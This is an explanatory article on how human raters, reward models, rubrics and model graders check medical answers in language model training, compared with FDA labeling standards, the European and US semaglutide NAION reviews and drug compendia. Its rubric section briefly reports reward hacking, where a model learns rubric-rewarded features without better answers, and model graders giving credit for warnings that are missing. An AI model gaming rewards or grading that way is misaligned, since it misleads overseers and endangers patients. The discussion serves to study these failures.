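# Human verification standards for medical claims in language model training

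## How an answer about a medicine is rated and used in training

Human verification standards for medical claims are rules for what evidence a health claim needs, who must check it, and how much time they get to check it before anyone relies on it. Drug regulators and publishers of drug reference works had such rules long before chatbots existed. Companies that build language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate text) now also pay people to check medical claims, because these people's judgements influence how the models answer.

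A patient who has just been prescribed lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, might ask a chatbot what the usual dose is and what side effects to expect. The model writes an answer within seconds, and normally nobody checks it before the patient reads it. Any human checking happened earlier, on other answers, while the company was training and testing the model.

More than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), posted in July. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at 230 million. The two posts word the category slightly differently, so some of the increase may reflect a difference in what was counted. Surveys of US adults give a better idea of what people ask. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi,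 Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons in June 2026, and 22% used them for information about treatments.

People often ask AI about medicines. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a late 2025 survey in which 46% of recent users of AI for health had asked about medication side effects. In the same group, 14% said the information had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider, although only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) gives a figure of 26% for questions about side effects or dosage, but Merck Manuals has its own AI search tool and so an interest in the subject.

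Conversation logs don't depend on users' memory. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers a year of ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in US panel. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any of 28 subjects. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives a figure of just over 5%, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's figure counts single messages worldwide.

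### What the answer has to get right

An answer about lisinopril can be checked against its drug label, the official prescribing information approved by a regulator (a long technical document, not the sticker on the bottle). Lisinopril's label includes a starting dose and a warning about a rare swelling of the face and throat. A pharmacist might instead open a compendium, a reference work on medicines that an editorial staff compiles and pharmacists and doctors use.

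In everyday speech, "side effect" can mean either an adverse event or an adverse reaction. An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a person taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that there is some basis to believe the medicine caused. If a patient on lisinopril develops a cough, the patient or a doctor may voluntarily report this adverse event, which is called a spontaneous report. The cough may still come from a cold. But if it stops when the patient stops the tablets and returns when the patient restarts them, or if coughs are more common among patients on lisinopril than among similar patients on a dummy pill, there is some basis to believe the medicine caused it. A chatbot answer that lists every reported event as a side effect claims more than the reports can support.

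An evidence standard is the kind and strength of evidence a claim needs before a reviewer accepts it. Under a strict standard, a reviewer might accept the lisinopril answer only if every side effect it mentions appears in the drug's label, while under a loose one, the reviewer might accept it if it sounds right to a doctor.

An error of commission in an answer is a wrong or harmful statement or recommendation, such as ten times the usual dose. An error of omission leaves out something the patient needed to be told or given, such as the warning about swelling. Omissions are probably harder for a hurried reader to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

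### From a comparison to a reward

During training, the model might write two answers to the lisinopril question. One is short and confident. It gives the usual starting dose, reminds the patient to follow the prescription, and lists dizziness and a dry cough as the side effects. The other is longer, adds the swelling, and tells the patient to get emergency help if it appears. A rater (anyone who grades or compares model answers, whatever their qualifications) picks the better answer or grades each one.

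Raters can judge only a tiny part of what a model writes, so the company collects many of their choices and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a rater would give an answer. In the usual version, the reward model assigns each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers determines the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scored answer. Equal numbers mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the raters' actual choices.

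The language model then writes new answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its original version. Training a model towards the answers that raters prefer, usually through a reward model, is called preference training.

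The drug label affects training only if a rater consults it, because a basic reward model learns only from the text of the answers and the raters' verdicts. If raters tend to prefer a short, confident answer that omits a warning, training does not penalize the language model for the omission, and the model can also start omitting warnings about medicines that no rater looked at.

Who rates the answer also matters. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full path from rating to training for health answers, which companies seldom publish. The team took 7,034 medical questions from public collections, each with two model answers and a label for the preferred one, mostly from general users. Three physicians then judged every pair themselves. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The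 physicians agreed with the original labels less often, on 60% to 64% of pairs. Physicians and lay users therefore want different things from a medical answer, but the gap is smaller than one might expect, and the physicians often disagreed with each other.

### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric is a written list of criteria with points for each, and it records the reasons for a rating, which a bare preference does not. For the lisinopril question, a rubric might give 8 points for the warning about swelling, 5 for telling the patient to keep to the prescribed dose, and 3 for mentioning the cough. The short answer would earn 8 of the 16 points. Training produces far too many answers for people to check against a rubric, so a model grader, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, usually does it. The total can then serve as the reward, with no separate reward model.

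In Lyu and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the three physicians decided which answer was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the result of the vote, then drafted 7 to 20 rubric items. One physician reviewed the draft, a second audited the changes, and the rubric passed only if both agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds. The drafting prompt had no place for a drug label or any other reference document, so a fact about lisinopril had to come from the two answers, GPT-5.1's training or the physicians.

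Even this was too expensive to do for every question. The team condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, and GPT-5.1 used them to write rubrics for 16,872 further questions, about 70% of all the examples, without a physician writing each one. Under one principle, an answer should state its limits and avoid definitive dosing when only an examination or test could settle the case. This is sensible advice for lisinopril, but it does not help a grader notice a wrong number.

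The training clearly moves the model towards the rubrics. A small open model that the team trained on the physician-checked examples rose from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard portion of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. But HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so the gain is weak evidence that the model now states any particular dose or side effect correctly more often.

Even a careful rubric can fail because of how answers are scored. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), another method that turns rubric items into a reward for health answers, every selected item counted equally during training and was marked as either met or not met. The short lisinopril answer meets two of three items, so it would earn 67%, compared with 50% under the weighted points. *Health-SCORE* also describes the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce features that the rubric rewards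 without giving better answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a cruder failure, "vacuous credit", in which model graders give a high score on a criterion even when the required information is missing from the answer. Such a grader could credit the short answer for a warning it never gave, however well the physicians had written the rubric.

### Ratings that train and ratings that only test

Some ratings never touch the model. A company can set questions and rubrics aside and use them only to measure how good the answers are. A pilot experiment by Lyu and colleagues illustrates why it should. They split HealthBench at random into 3,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing, and had GPT-5.1 write model answers to the first group with the rubrics in view. A small model that learned from those answers improved from 41.3% to about 52% on the questions it had trained on. On the other 2,000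 it showed no lasting improvement. The first number alone would have looked like progress in medicine. (The pilot also turned a published test into training material, which anyone can do once a test is public.)

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company uses its ratings to test a model or to train it. One OpenAI post reports that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria" that researchers use to measure the models. OpenAI's July post mentions "dedicated training" for health conversations and, separately, physician rubrics for measuring progress. Neither post states whether the physicians' grades are also used in training. The difference matters to the patient with the lisinopril question because a wrong approval used in training can teach the model the error, while one used in testing makes the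 model look better than it is.

### Why raw agreement can mislead

Companies and researchers often defend their ratings by pointing to inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same grade. The raw percentage can look high when nearly all answers get the same grade anyway. Suppose two raters each grade 100 answers about lisinopril, and each finds 90 acceptable:

| | Second rater: acceptable | Second rater: unacceptable |
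|---|---|---|
| First rater: acceptable | 83 | 7 |
| First rater: unacceptable | 7 | 3 |

The two raters agree on 86 of the 100 answers. But if each had approved 90 answers at random, they would on average both approve 81 and both reject 1, and so agree on 82. The statistic kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the table, at least one rater rejected 17 answers, but both rejected only 3 of those, and the bad answers matter most for safety.

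Real data show the same pattern. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted rubric criteria into types. Their raw agreement was 0.80, but chance alone would have given 0.65, so kappa was about 0.43. The physicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.47, which is moderate.

When raters disagree, a team can send the case to adjudication, a further review that settles the disagreement, or it can count votes, as Lyu and colleagues did for the preferences. Voting takes less work, but it meant that a two-to-one split counted the same as a unanimous choice when GPT-5.1 drafted the rubric. A physician dissented in 44.8% of the pairs.

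### The three points of comparison

Drug regulators, compendium editors and chatbot raters do very different work, but the checking in each case can be described by what evidence a claim must have, who reviews it, and how long the reviewer has. Published accounts of model training tend to be vaguest about review time.

Lyu and colleagues report enough to estimate how long physicians spent on each reading. Their 111 physicians, most of them from surgery, internal medicine and other hospital departments, were paid $24 an hour and worked 632.2 hours, or 5.4 minutes for each of the 7,034 examples. Two physicians read every rubric in every round, and the average rubric took 1.34 rounds. If the hours cover only the rubric work, each reading took about two minutes. If they also include the three initial judgements of each pair, the average for each reading or judgement falls to just under one minute,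 which leaves hardly any time to open a drug label and find the right passage.

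## How drug regulators decide which side effects to list

A physician who opened the lisinopril label would find dozens of possible harms, spread over several sections with different evidence standards. The manufacturer writes the label and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Both must follow a federal regulation, section 201.57 in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). The FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) gives more detailed but nonbinding advice on listing side effects.

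### The threshold of "some basis to believe"

The regulation's definition of an adverse reaction includes the phrase "some basis to believe." The FDA changed the definition when it overhauled label formats, to make the list more useful to health professionals, according to the Federal Register's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006). An exhaustive list may protect a company from accusations of hiding something, but it makes the important entries hard to find. The FDA therefore advises companies to leave out events that are infrequent and minor, that people often have without the drug, or that the drug could not plausibly cause.

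"Some basis" is a low threshold for listing a side effect. FDA slides show reactions with a definitely established cause as a subset of adverse reactions. To state on the label that a drug works, a company needs much more, usually substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. Statements about benefit and harm on the same label can therefore rest on very different evidence. This seems sensible, since patients usually lose more by not hearing of a real harm than by hearing of a doubtful one.

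The FDA names seven factors that can provide a basis. Applied to lisinopril and cough, they lead to these questions:

| Factor | Question about lisinopril and cough |
|---|---|
| Frequency of reporting | How often do people report a cough? |
| Comparison with placebo | Do more patients cough on lisinopril than on a dummy pill? |
| Dose-response | Do more patients cough at higher doses? |
| Pharmacology | Does the way lisinopril works make a cough plausible? |
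| Timing | Did the cough begin after the patient started the tablets? |
| Challenge and dechallenge | Does the cough stop when the patient stops the tablets, and return when the patient restarts them? |
| Related drugs | Do similar drugs cause a cough? |

The FDA does not weight these factors or set a minimum number. It calls the decision a matter of judgement, so two competent reviewers can disagree about the same evidence.

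Drug safety staff who want a more reproducible method can score individual cases on the Naranjo scale, published in 1981. Its ten questions give a total between −4 and 13. A score of 9 or more makes the drug a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one. Suppose a patient's cough began after the first lisinopril tablets (2 points), stopped when the patient stopped taking them (1) and returned when the patient restarted (2). Earlier reports of the same reaction add 1 point, and the absence of another likely cause adds 2, for a total of 8, or "probable". If the patient also had a cold, the question about other causes would subtract 1 point instead of adding 2, and the total would be 5, the lowest "probable" score. Without the restart, this patient's total would be 3, or "possible".

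The WHO-UMC system, which the World Health Organization developed with its monitoring centre in Uppsala, uses verbal categories instead of points. They run from "certain" to "unlikely", with two more for cases that lack information. A case is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but an illness or another drug could also explain it. Both tools are limited because they assess one patient at a time. Even a thousand "possible" cases don't prove that a drug causes a symptom, because something else, such as a cold, could have caused it in each patient. The FDA's factors include the comparison with placebo, which can separate the drug's effects from those of other causes.

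### Separate lists for trials and spontaneous reports

The regulation requires separate lists for adverse reactions from clinical trials and those from spontaneous reports. In a trial, the company knows how many patients took the drug and how many of them had the event, and it usually knows the same for a comparison group. The label must show the event rate for each group unless the company cannot determine the rates or the comparison would mislead. The FDA prefers rates from placebo-controlled or dose-response trials, even when the company has a larger dataset without a placebo group.

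An event can be common in a trial and still stay off the list. If 12% of patients report headaches on the drug and 12% on placebo, the company should normally leave headache out, unless other evidence, such as the timing, suggests the drug caused it. A reaction can also be missed when it is recorded under several names. If 1% of patients report sedation, another 1% somnolence and another 1% drowsiness, each term falls below a 2% cutoff, even though 3% of patients had the same reaction. The FDA therefore advises companies to group such terms.

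The FDA also advises companies to omit significance tests unless they planned the comparison in advance and designed the study to test it. A large trial can record hundreds of kinds of events. Even if the drug has no effect, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

Spontaneous reports come from people who suspect that a drug caused a reaction. The summary at the front of a US label must tell readers how to report suspected reactions to the manufacturer and the FDA (vaccines have a separate system, VAERS). These reports can reveal harms that are too rare to appear in trials or that mainly affect patients the trials excluded. But they don't provide a reliable count of the people who took the drug, and many cases may go unreported. Twenty reports could mean 20 cases among a million patients, or 400 cases among 50,000 patients if only one in 20 was reported.

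Companies and reviewers typically decide whether a spontaneously reported event belongs on the label by looking at how serious it is, how many reports there are, and how strong the evidence is that the drug caused it. The label usually omits the number of reports because that number soon goes out of date. The FDA recommends introducing the list with a warning that such reports do not always make it possible to reliably estimate how often an event occurs or to establish whether the drug caused it.

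### Why one case of liver failure can be enough

Some serious events rarely happen to people who take no drugs. The FDA's examples include liver failure, agranulocytosis (a severe loss of white blood cells) and rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown). Labels generally list such an event after only one or two cases, unless the drug was clearly not the cause. Heart attacks among elderly patients may not be listed even after many more cases, if there are no more than would be expected without the drug.

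A calculation with invented rates shows why. Suppose 5,000 elderly patients take a new drug for a year. If liver failure would strike one in 500,000 of them each year without the drug, the expected number of cases is 0.01, and the chance of seeing even one is about 1%. A single case is 100 times the expected number. If heart attacks would strike 1% of such patients each year without the drug, the expected number is 50, and 52 would be unremarkable.

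By the same calculation, chance alone makes the number of heart attacks vary by about seven in either direction, so a drug that caused five extra could easily escape notice. Detecting a small increase in a common event takes a large controlled trial. The rule for rare events can produce false alarms, because reviewers watch for many kinds of rare event across many drugs, and some lone cases will be coincidences. The FDA accepts some false alarms when the event can be fatal.

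For serious, infrequent events, the FDA looks for a reason to suspect the drug, such as the timing, the drug's known pharmacology or a higher rate than expected. It is stricter about infrequent, non-serious events, which a company should list only when there is strong evidence that the drug caused them. Examples include a reaction that stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they restart it, or a marked imbalance between drug and control groups in a large trial. A doubtful report may therefore be enough to list liver failure but not an odd taste.

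The regulation is stricter about comparisons between drugs. To state that its drug causes fewer or milder reactions than another, a company needs adequate and well-controlled studies, unless the FDA waives the requirement. For biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, the regulation requires substantial evidence. Separate trials of each drug are not normally enough, because their patients, doses and methods differ. Even a direct comparison can mislead if the other drug's dose was too high.

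Claims that a drug does not cause a reaction are also hard to support. The FDA allows them if an adequately designed and sized trial has convincingly shown that the reaction is absent. If none of 300 patients has the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without a case. A chatbot answer telling a patient that lisinopril does not cause hair loss would need this sort of evidence, but the lisinopril label lists hair loss.

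### Vague words and individual opinions

The FDA discourages the words "rare", "infrequent" and "frequent" because readers interpret them differently. "Rare" may mean one in 100 to one patient and one in a million to another. The FDA prefers a stated range, such as fewer than one in 500. It also objects to "well-tolerated", which has no agreed meaning.

The FDA discourages companies from calculating the rate of a reaction using only the cases that investigators blamed on the drug. Investigators are usually doctors who have examined the patients, but their opinions introduce bias and inconsistency. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients on lisinopril cough, and 35 of 1,000 on placebo. If the investigators blame 40 of the 60 coughs on colds, they will report a rate of 2%. Other investigators might blame only 20 on colds and report 4%. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because colds should be about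 equally common in both. The rate of coughing is 2.5 percentage points higher on lisinopril, regardless of how investigators explain each case.

Graders who rely only on professional judgement will have trouble checking a chatbot's claims about how common a side effect is. A physician who remembers patients coughing on lisinopril may suspect that the drug causes a cough, but those memories are a poor way to estimate how often it does.

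### Warnings, contraindications and the box

The regulation sets further requirements for the more prominent sections of the label:

| Section of the label | How serious the harm must be | Evidence that the drug causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | Any level, though minor infrequent events need stronger evidence | Some basis to believe |
| Warnings and precautions | Clinically significant, including reactions that are potentially fatal, serious or preventable | Reasonable evidence of a causal association, without definite proof |
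| Contraindications (situations in which patients should not take the drug) | The risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | A known hazard, not a theoretical possibility |
| Boxed warning | Particularly a risk of death or serious injury | Ordinarily data from patients, though serious harm in animals can be enough |

Under the regulation, a company must add a warning once the evidence reasonably links the drug to a clinically significant hazard. More patients could be harmed if it had to wait for definite proof. A contraindication requires a known hazard, which is understandable because it takes a treatment away from a group of patients. For example, a drug's label should not list severe allergy as a contraindication if nobody has shown that the drug causes severe allergic reactions.

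Under the FDA's draft guidance *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2006), whether a reaction is clinically significant depends partly on the illness being treated. Nausea might deserve a warning on a drug for hay fever but not on one for cancer. A warning can also cover a reaction that no patient on the drug has yet had, if similar drugs or animal studies indicate that it is likely. The draft allows a contraindication on the same grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the regulation's exclusion of theoretical possibilities.

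Under the draft, the ordinary uses of a boxed warning include warning of reactions so serious that doctors must weigh them against the benefit, and of serious reactions that careful use can prevent. The box does not indicate the strongest proof, so a grader who assumes that the most prominent warning is also the most certain would misread the label.

### What the lisinopril label contains

Upsher-Smith's *ZESTRIL (lisinopril) tablets, for oral use* (2025), the label for a brand of lisinopril, has a boxed warning about pregnancy. Lisinopril acts on the renin-angiotensin system, which helps regulate blood pressure, and drugs that act on this system can injure or kill a developing fetus. The label tells patients to stop taking the drug as soon as they learn they are pregnant. A chatbot answer that covered cough, dizziness and swelling but not pregnancy would leave out the only risk in the boxed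 warning, a serious omission for a patient who could become pregnant.

Lisinopril's label covers angioedema, a type of swelling, in two of its prominent sections. The swelling can affect the face, lips, tongue and throat at any time during treatment, and some cases have been fatal. The warnings section therefore tells doctors to stop the drug promptly if it occurs. The contraindications section rules out lisinopril for patients who have had angioedema on a related drug, and for those with the hereditary form or a form of unknown cause. Anyone grading an answer about angioedema would have to check both sections.

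Cough is much less dangerous, but it has the clearest kind of evidence, a comparison with placebo. In trials for high blood pressure, three reactions were more common on lisinopril than on placebo by at least two percentage points: headache (3.8 points), dizziness (3.5) and cough (2.5). The label does not give the rates for either group, so a reader cannot tell whether 3% or 13% of the patients on lisinopril coughed. A chatbot answer stating that "2.5% of patients get a cough" would misreport the difference between groups as a rate.

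Other parts of the label fall short of the FDA's advice. One list covers reactions in at least 1% of trial patients, without placebo rates, and includes fatigue, flatulence and dry mouth. It also includes "rare cases" of bone marrow depression and toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin that almost certainly affected fewer than 1% of patients. A rater who checks only whether a reaction appears on the label could approve an answer that presents this skin reaction as about as likely as dry mouth.

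The list from spontaneous reports includes low sodium, mood changes, confusion, hallucinations and psoriasis. A chatbot answer can fairly mention hallucinations as something people have reported, but listing them next to dizziness without explanation would suggest that the two are similarly common and supported by similar evidence.

Even the usual dose depends on the patient. For adults with high blood pressure, the label recommends a starting dose of 10 mg a day, but 5 mg for those who also take a diuretic (a drug that makes the body lose water and salt) or have moderately severe kidney impairment, and 2.5 mg for those on dialysis. The usual range for high blood pressure is then 20 to 40 mg a day. An answer that gives only the 10 mg figure matches the label, but a patient on a diuretic who followed it would start on twice the recommended dose.

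Labels also change. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Zestril from December 2014 does not list sacubitril, a heart failure drug, among its contraindications. By March 2020, Upsher-Smith's *Full Prescribing Information* ruled out taking the two drugs together, or within 36 hours of switching between them. A grader with the older label could approve a dangerous combination. A recent label can still contain old figures, since the excess rates of headache, dizziness and cough are the same in the 2014, 2020 and 2025 versions.

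All this makes it harder than it looks to check an answer about lisinopril's dose and side effects, such as one that Google's contractors had to rate.

### Semaglutide and a rare eye condition

The lisinopril label shows the result of many past decisions, but not how regulators reached them. A recent European review of semaglutide is easier to follow. Semaglutide is the active substance in Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy, which treat diabetes or obesity. Regulators were concerned that it might cause NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy), in which reduced blood flow damages the optic nerve and can cause permanent vision loss.

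The Danish regulator received its first report of the eye disease NAION in a patient taking semaglutide in July 2024 and had 19 such reports by 10 December, according to *EMA investigating potential semaglutide link to eye disease* (Moran, 2025). That month, two University of Southern Denmark studies that compared patients using national registers suggested that semaglutide more than doubled the risk of NAION (Ophthalmology Times, 2025). Unlike the spontaneous reports, the registers showed how many people took the drug and provided a comparison group.

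Denmark asked for a European review, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assigned it to its safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). The EMA announced the start of the review in *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 13-16 January 2025* (2025). At that point, two recent observational studies suggested a higher risk and two did not. The EMA calls such information a safety signal, meaning it suggests a possible new causal link and warrants further investigation. Patients with type 2 diabetes may already have a higher risk of NAION, so a simple comparison with healthy people could have made an effect of the disease look like an effect of the drug.

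The committee examined laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, reports from patients already using the drug, and the medical literature. The EMA published its conclusion on 6 June 2025 in *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect*. Several large studies suggested that semaglutide roughly doubled the risk of NAION in adults with type 2 diabetes, adding about one case per 10,000 person-years of treatment (a person-year is one person taking the drug for one year). Clinical trials also suggested a slightly higher risk with semaglutide than with placebo.

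The EMA recommended that companies list NAION as a "very rare" side effect in the product information, the European counterpart of the US label. Patients with a sudden loss of vision should contact a doctor without delay, and should stop semaglutide if the doctor confirms NAION. The recommendation then went to the EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, which adopts the agency's opinion.

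"Very rare" has a fixed meaning here, up to one in 10,000 people taking the drug, which partly addresses the FDA's objection to such words. But it fits poorly with the estimate that semaglutide doubles the risk and adds one case per 10,000 person-years. That estimate implies a yearly rate of about one per 10,000 without the drug and two with it. If the yearly rate stayed constant, a patient who took semaglutide for five years would face an added risk of about five in 10,000. The two figures could both be right, because the studies covered people with type 2 diabetes and the "very rare" category covers all users, but the yearly rate is more informative for a patient on long-term treatment.

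The Danish Medicines Agency announced the same conclusion under a more cautious title, *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*. The agency had received 28 reports by 31 May 2025. Publicity may explain some of the increase since December, because doctors who have read about a possible side effect are more likely to recognize and report it.

The FDA acted 17 months after the European conclusion, and its action was broader. On 9 November 2026, the FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) announced required label changes for all GLP-1 receptor agonists, drugs that imitate a gut hormone, including semaglutide, tirzepatide and orforglipron. Companies must describe a potential increased risk of NAION in the warnings and precautions section, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). The US regulation lets warnings cover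 hazards expected for a whole class of drugs.

The FDA's review of 126 trials found a 68% higher rate of NAION among users of these drugs but did not establish a causal link, according to Cirrone's *FDA orders new warning labels on Ozempic, Wegovy over rare risk* (2026). The trial analysis included only 15 probable cases, and the animal data revealed no mechanism. If the 68% figure comes from those 15 cases and the groups were equally large, about nine cases would have been in the drug group. Chance alone would put at least that many there about 30% of the time. A separate study gave different results depending on the comparison drug, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Orders GLP-1 Drug Labels to Add Warning on Rare Eye Risk* (2026).

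These trial figures would be weak evidence on their own, but the FDA could also consider other studies, and a warning requires only reasonable evidence. A careful chatbot answer would describe NAION as a rare, potential risk that may cause permanent vision loss, and would tell the patient to seek help if their sight suddenly changes. Saying that semaglutide causes blindness would overstate the American finding, and patients told that there is no proven link would miss a warning they need.

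### Reviewers, review times and weak points

Groups of specialists make these decisions. FDA review teams include physicians, pharmacologists, toxicologists and statisticians, who can question the company's analysis and its proposed wording. Each EU country appoints a member to PRAC, the EU's drug safety committee, and the European Commission adds independent experts and representatives of patients and health professionals. Manufacturers, which profit from the drugs, supply much of the data and draft the labels, and the main safeguard is the regulators' power to demand changes.

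PRAC's semaglutide review took just under five months, and the committee reached its conclusion 11 months after the first Danish report. For a new active substance, the FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, after a 60-day check of whether the application is ready for review. These reviews cover the whole application, including whether the drug works. These periods don't measure hours of work, so they can't be compared directly with the minute or two that physicians spent on each reading in the study by Lyu and colleagues. But regulators have time to request missing data and consult other specialists, while a rater with a few minutes does not.

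The reporting system still misses many side effects. Patients may not connect a symptom with a medicine, and busy doctors may not report it. Reporting probably works best for sudden, unusual events soon after a patient starts a drug, and worst for common illnesses that appear years later. A small number of reports is therefore poor evidence that a drug is safe, and a large number may only mean that many people take it.

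Updates can also be slow. The FDA urges companies to review the adverse reactions section at least once a year, and companies must revise a label when new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading. When the FDA notifies a company of a required safety change, the company has 30 days under US law to propose new wording or argue against the change. Until the new label appears, anyone who checks an answer only against the old one can miss a risk that the regulator has already announced, as can compendium editors who rely on labels. Checkers can find some recent changes on the front page of a US label, which must list major changes to the warnings, contraindications and certain other sections for at least a year.

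Ratings of chatbot answers have no such update rule. In October 2026, a rater may have had good reason to approve an answer about semaglutide that didn't warn about NAION. If a company still uses that rating for training after 9 November, it rewards the model for leaving out a warning that the FDA now requires on the label.

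## How drug compendia check what they publish

A rater who wants to check an answer about lisinopril quickly will probably open a compendium instead of the label. Most pharmacists consult a drug database at least once a day, according to survey evidence in *Evaluation of adverse drug reaction formatting in drug information databases* (McConachie, Volgyi and colleagues, 2020). Three widely used American compendia are AHFS Drug Information (from a society of hospital pharmacists), Micromedex (from Merative) and Lexicomp (from Wolters Kluwer, which now sells it as UpToDate Lexidrug). British prescribers use the British National Formulary (BNF).

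### From the label to an entry

Pharmaceutical Press, which publishes the BNF, classes a side effect as a "clinical fact" in *About BNF + BNFC*. Editors usually take it from the manufacturer's product information and don't have to search the literature first. They may then verify or expand it using other standard sources. Recommendations about what the reader should do take more work. The writer looks for product information and good guidelines that answer the clinical question, then searches for studies, and turns to expert opinion only if the published evidence is missing or weak.

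An update to the British National Formulary (BNF) begins with a trigger, such as a safety alert or a reader's comment. *Development of a BNF drug monograph* (Gardner, 2025) describes the steps that follow. One clinical writer drafts the change, a second checks it against the sources, and a more senior writer approves it. If the change involves a dose, a fourth writer checks the number. These writers are pharmacists or pharmacy graduates. A committee that includes doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lay members reviews complex or contentious changes, but few of these go to outside peer reviewers, because that delays publication. The BNF updates its online content monthly and aims to consider every recommendation for review every three to four years.

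A new side effect of lisinopril would therefore pass through at least three people, all with access to the source. By comparison, two physicians checked each rubric in the study by Lyu and colleagues.

The American publishers give less detail. Wolters Kluwer's *Drug information editorial excellence and integrity*, from February 2024, describes a staff of more than 150, including over 70 pharmacists. They monitor new research and industry activity daily and can call on more than 260 outside consultants. According to Merative's *Micromedex comprehensive evidence built upon robust editorial review methodologies*, Micromedex staff monitor about 8,500 journals, and editorial board members also review critical content. Pharmacy Times' *ASHP Releases AHFS Drug Information 2017 Edition* reports that drug information pharmacists and editorial staff research the AHFS entries.

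These accounts don't include how many hours editors spend on an entry. The closest figure is for another compendium, Clinical Pharmacology, whose review process took one to four weeks in 2008, though its editors could publish urgent updates within hours.

### Grades for treatments but seldom for side effects

The BNF grades its recommendations from A to E. Grade A requires a top-quality guideline or strong trial evidence that applies directly to the patients in question. Case reports can support only a grade D, and expert advice or clinical experience only a grade E. Editors don't base recommendations on studies with a high risk of bias. *How Pharmaceutical Press ensures content is evidence-based* (Akintunde, 2026) describes a further mark, M, for advice that comes directly from the manufacturer.

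Micromedex separately rates a treatment's efficacy, the strength of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. In Thomson's *Recommendation, Evidence and Efficacy Ratings*, an older document from a former publisher, Class I means that a treatment has proven useful and Class III means that doctors should avoid it. The Wolters Kluwer brochure does not describe a grading scheme for Lexidrug.

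Both published schemes mainly rate how far readers can trust treatment advice. A grader who sees an A on a BNF page can't assume that the side effects listed there met a similar standard. The BNF also doesn't give full references for everything, because its entries have to be short and its users said in a national consultation that they didn't want them.

### Conflicts of interest

Micromedex has the most specific published rules. Merative's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) covers employees, outside advisers and their partners. People cannot work on content development if they have worked for a drug company in the past six months, hold more than $100,000 of stock in one company, or have received more than $100,000 in fees from one company in the past year. People with interests below those limits can take part, but Micromedex publicly discloses any interest between $25,000 and $100,000.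 The limits apply to each company separately, so an adviser could receive $24,000 from each of four companies without reaching any of them. Merative prefers people without relevant ties where it can find them, but it can waive the rules for someone with rare expertise.

AHFS screens its expert committee members before each review of an off-label use (one not on the drug's label) and selects people without relevant conflicts of interest, according to its *FAQs for Expert Advisory Committee Members*. It can also grant waivers. AHFS staff make the final decision after advice from expert reviewers, according to its *Publisher Info*. The BNF requires committee members, advisers and peer reviewers to declare conflicts and then manages them, but its public account gives no monetary limits.

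These rules cover the people who edit and review, but much of the raw material still comes from manufacturers.

### What Medicare requires

The US government has a direct financial interest in the quality of compendia because Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses them to decide whether to pay for off-label cancer treatments. The rules are in section 414.930 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, explains how it applies them in *Revision of Definition of Compendia as Authoritative Source* (2010).

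A compendium must summarize each drug's pharmacology and be indexed by drug. CMS also considers ten desirable characteristics, including broad coverage, quick processing, a detailed description of the evidence for every listing, and criteria, set and published in advance, for weighing that evidence. A compendium should explicitly list uses that are "not recommended" or "equivocal", so readers can distinguish a rejected use from one nobody has assessed.

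Since 2010, a recognized compendium must also have a public process for evaluating treatments and identifying conflicts of interest. The publisher must make available the evidence considered, the names of the people who took a substantive part, and the minutes and voting records. These must stay available for at least five years, including three on the compendium's website.

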